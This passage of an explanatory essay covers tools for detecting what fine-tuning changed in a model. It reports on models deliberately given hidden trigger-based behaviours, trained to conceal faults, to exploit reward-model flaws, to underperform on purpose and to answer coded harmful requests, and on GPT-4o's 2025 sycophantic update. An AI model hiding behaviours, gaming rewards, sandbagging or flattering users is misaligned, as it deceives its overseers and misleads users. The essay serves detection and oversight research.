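Newer crosscoders find more of the changes that matter. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves some features for differences between the versions. In tests on ten models, each deliberately given a narrow change by researchers, it found features related to the change in all ten, compared with six for the best earlier method. The researchers confirmed the features by strengthening them and watching the model's behaviour change. However, they knew what change to look for, and a developer checking a real update would not.

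Anthropic's tool makes a similar comparison between models with different designs. It has one set of features for what the models share and a separate set for each model. It found a feature for rhetoric that follows the Chinese Communist Party's line in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B but not in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The tool found this feature in all five runs. When the researchers suppressed it, Qwen became willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The tool also found a feature for American superiority in Llama, but suppressing it made no noticeable difference.

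A single comparison can produce thousands of features, and Anthropic says only a small fraction may correspond to real risks. Specialists would have to sort through the features before a doctor saw any of them. They would also need access to the models' weights, which companies often keep private. As of March 2026, Anthropic's researchers had used the tool only on open models and not on the most advanced ones.

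### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel and colleagues developed Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method for getting a fine-tuned model to answer questions about how fine-tuning changed it. The method trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to the model before asking.

The adapter learns from updates whose effects are already known. The researchers fine-tuned a language model in 4,760 different ways, each time teaching it to bring up one topic whenever a message contained a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these updates and tested it on the other 100. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the researchers simply asked the model what it had been trained on.

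A second adapter, trained to summarize news stories the model had learned through fine-tuning, scored 4.22. Neither adapter worked on the other's task, where both scored about 1.2. The researchers also trained adapters to report the secret codes instead of the topics, and these failed on all 100 test updates for each of five models.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made the idea work on a wider range of updates by using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and eight kinds of planted behaviour. They tested the adapter on 56 models that other researchers had given hidden faults and trained not to reveal them. An AI investigator had ten guesses to name each model's fault. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool.

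In another test, the model had learned 52 habits that exploit flaws in the system used to score its answers during training. With the adapter, the model's answers disclosed 16 of these habits, compared with 2 without it. But the answers never mentioned that the model was trying to get high scores, so a reader would have learned about some of the habits without learning what connects them.

Some reports are false. When the researchers applied the adapter to two models trained to hide their abilities by deliberately performing badly, 33.0% of the responses mentioned such behaviour, compared with 15.8% of the responses from models with other faults. If one in ten updated models hid their abilities this way, a response reporting it would be right only about 19% of the time.

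The adapters also had trouble describing when a behaviour appears. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests written in code. For seven of them, the adapter revealed at least once that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but it never mentioned the code. This is a serious gap for someone like the readmission doctor, who most needs to know which patients an update affects.

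Real updates rarely have a single planted behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines side effects, such as a customer-service model becoming more willing to help with crimes after training on ordinary conversations. The researchers collected 213 published fine-tuned models and measured how each one's responses to harmful requests differed from the original model's. Their adapter receives the original model's activity and the change made by fine-tuning as separate inputs. It generally described safety changes better than earlier adapters did, both in models it had not been trained on and in new categories of harm.

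The researchers see this as a first check that takes few resources and comes before full safety tests. It works only for models that can answer questions in words, so it would not help with a readmission model that outputs only a risk.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

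According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model during training for responses like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify the dangerous part of the change.

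Dumas and colleagues suggest, as does Anthropic, that comparing the two versions might have exposed the problem, though neither tested this on GPT-4o. But comparing answers to ordinary prompts might well have produced a description of the new version as "warmer and more supportive", which would have been true and might have sounded like an improvement.

To see the danger, OpenAI would have had to compare how the versions responded to people who were mistaken, angry or about to do something rash. For example, it could have given both versions 500 messages describing bad plans and 500 describing good ones, then counted how often each version encouraged the user. It would also have had to test with some long-term users' accounts, because ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

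Separating good plans from bad ones matters because it shows what the model's approval is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of people's plans are good, and that the old version approved 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. Its approval then meant that a plan had an 80% chance of being good. If the new version approves 95% of good plans and 70% of bad ones, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.70} \approx 58\%$$

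A user who had learned to trust the old version's approval would trust the new version's approval far too much. Telling her that the model had become more agreeable would help, but she could tell from a figure like this how much less to rely on its approval.

Someone would still have had to act on the comparison. OpenAI knew before the launch that some of its testers were uneasy, but released the update anyway because the users in the trial had liked it. The company has since said it will block a launch over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

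OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it gave too little detail about the changes in its release notes. It promised to list known limitations when announcing future small updates. Such a list would not have included the sycophancy, because OpenAI recognized it only after the release.
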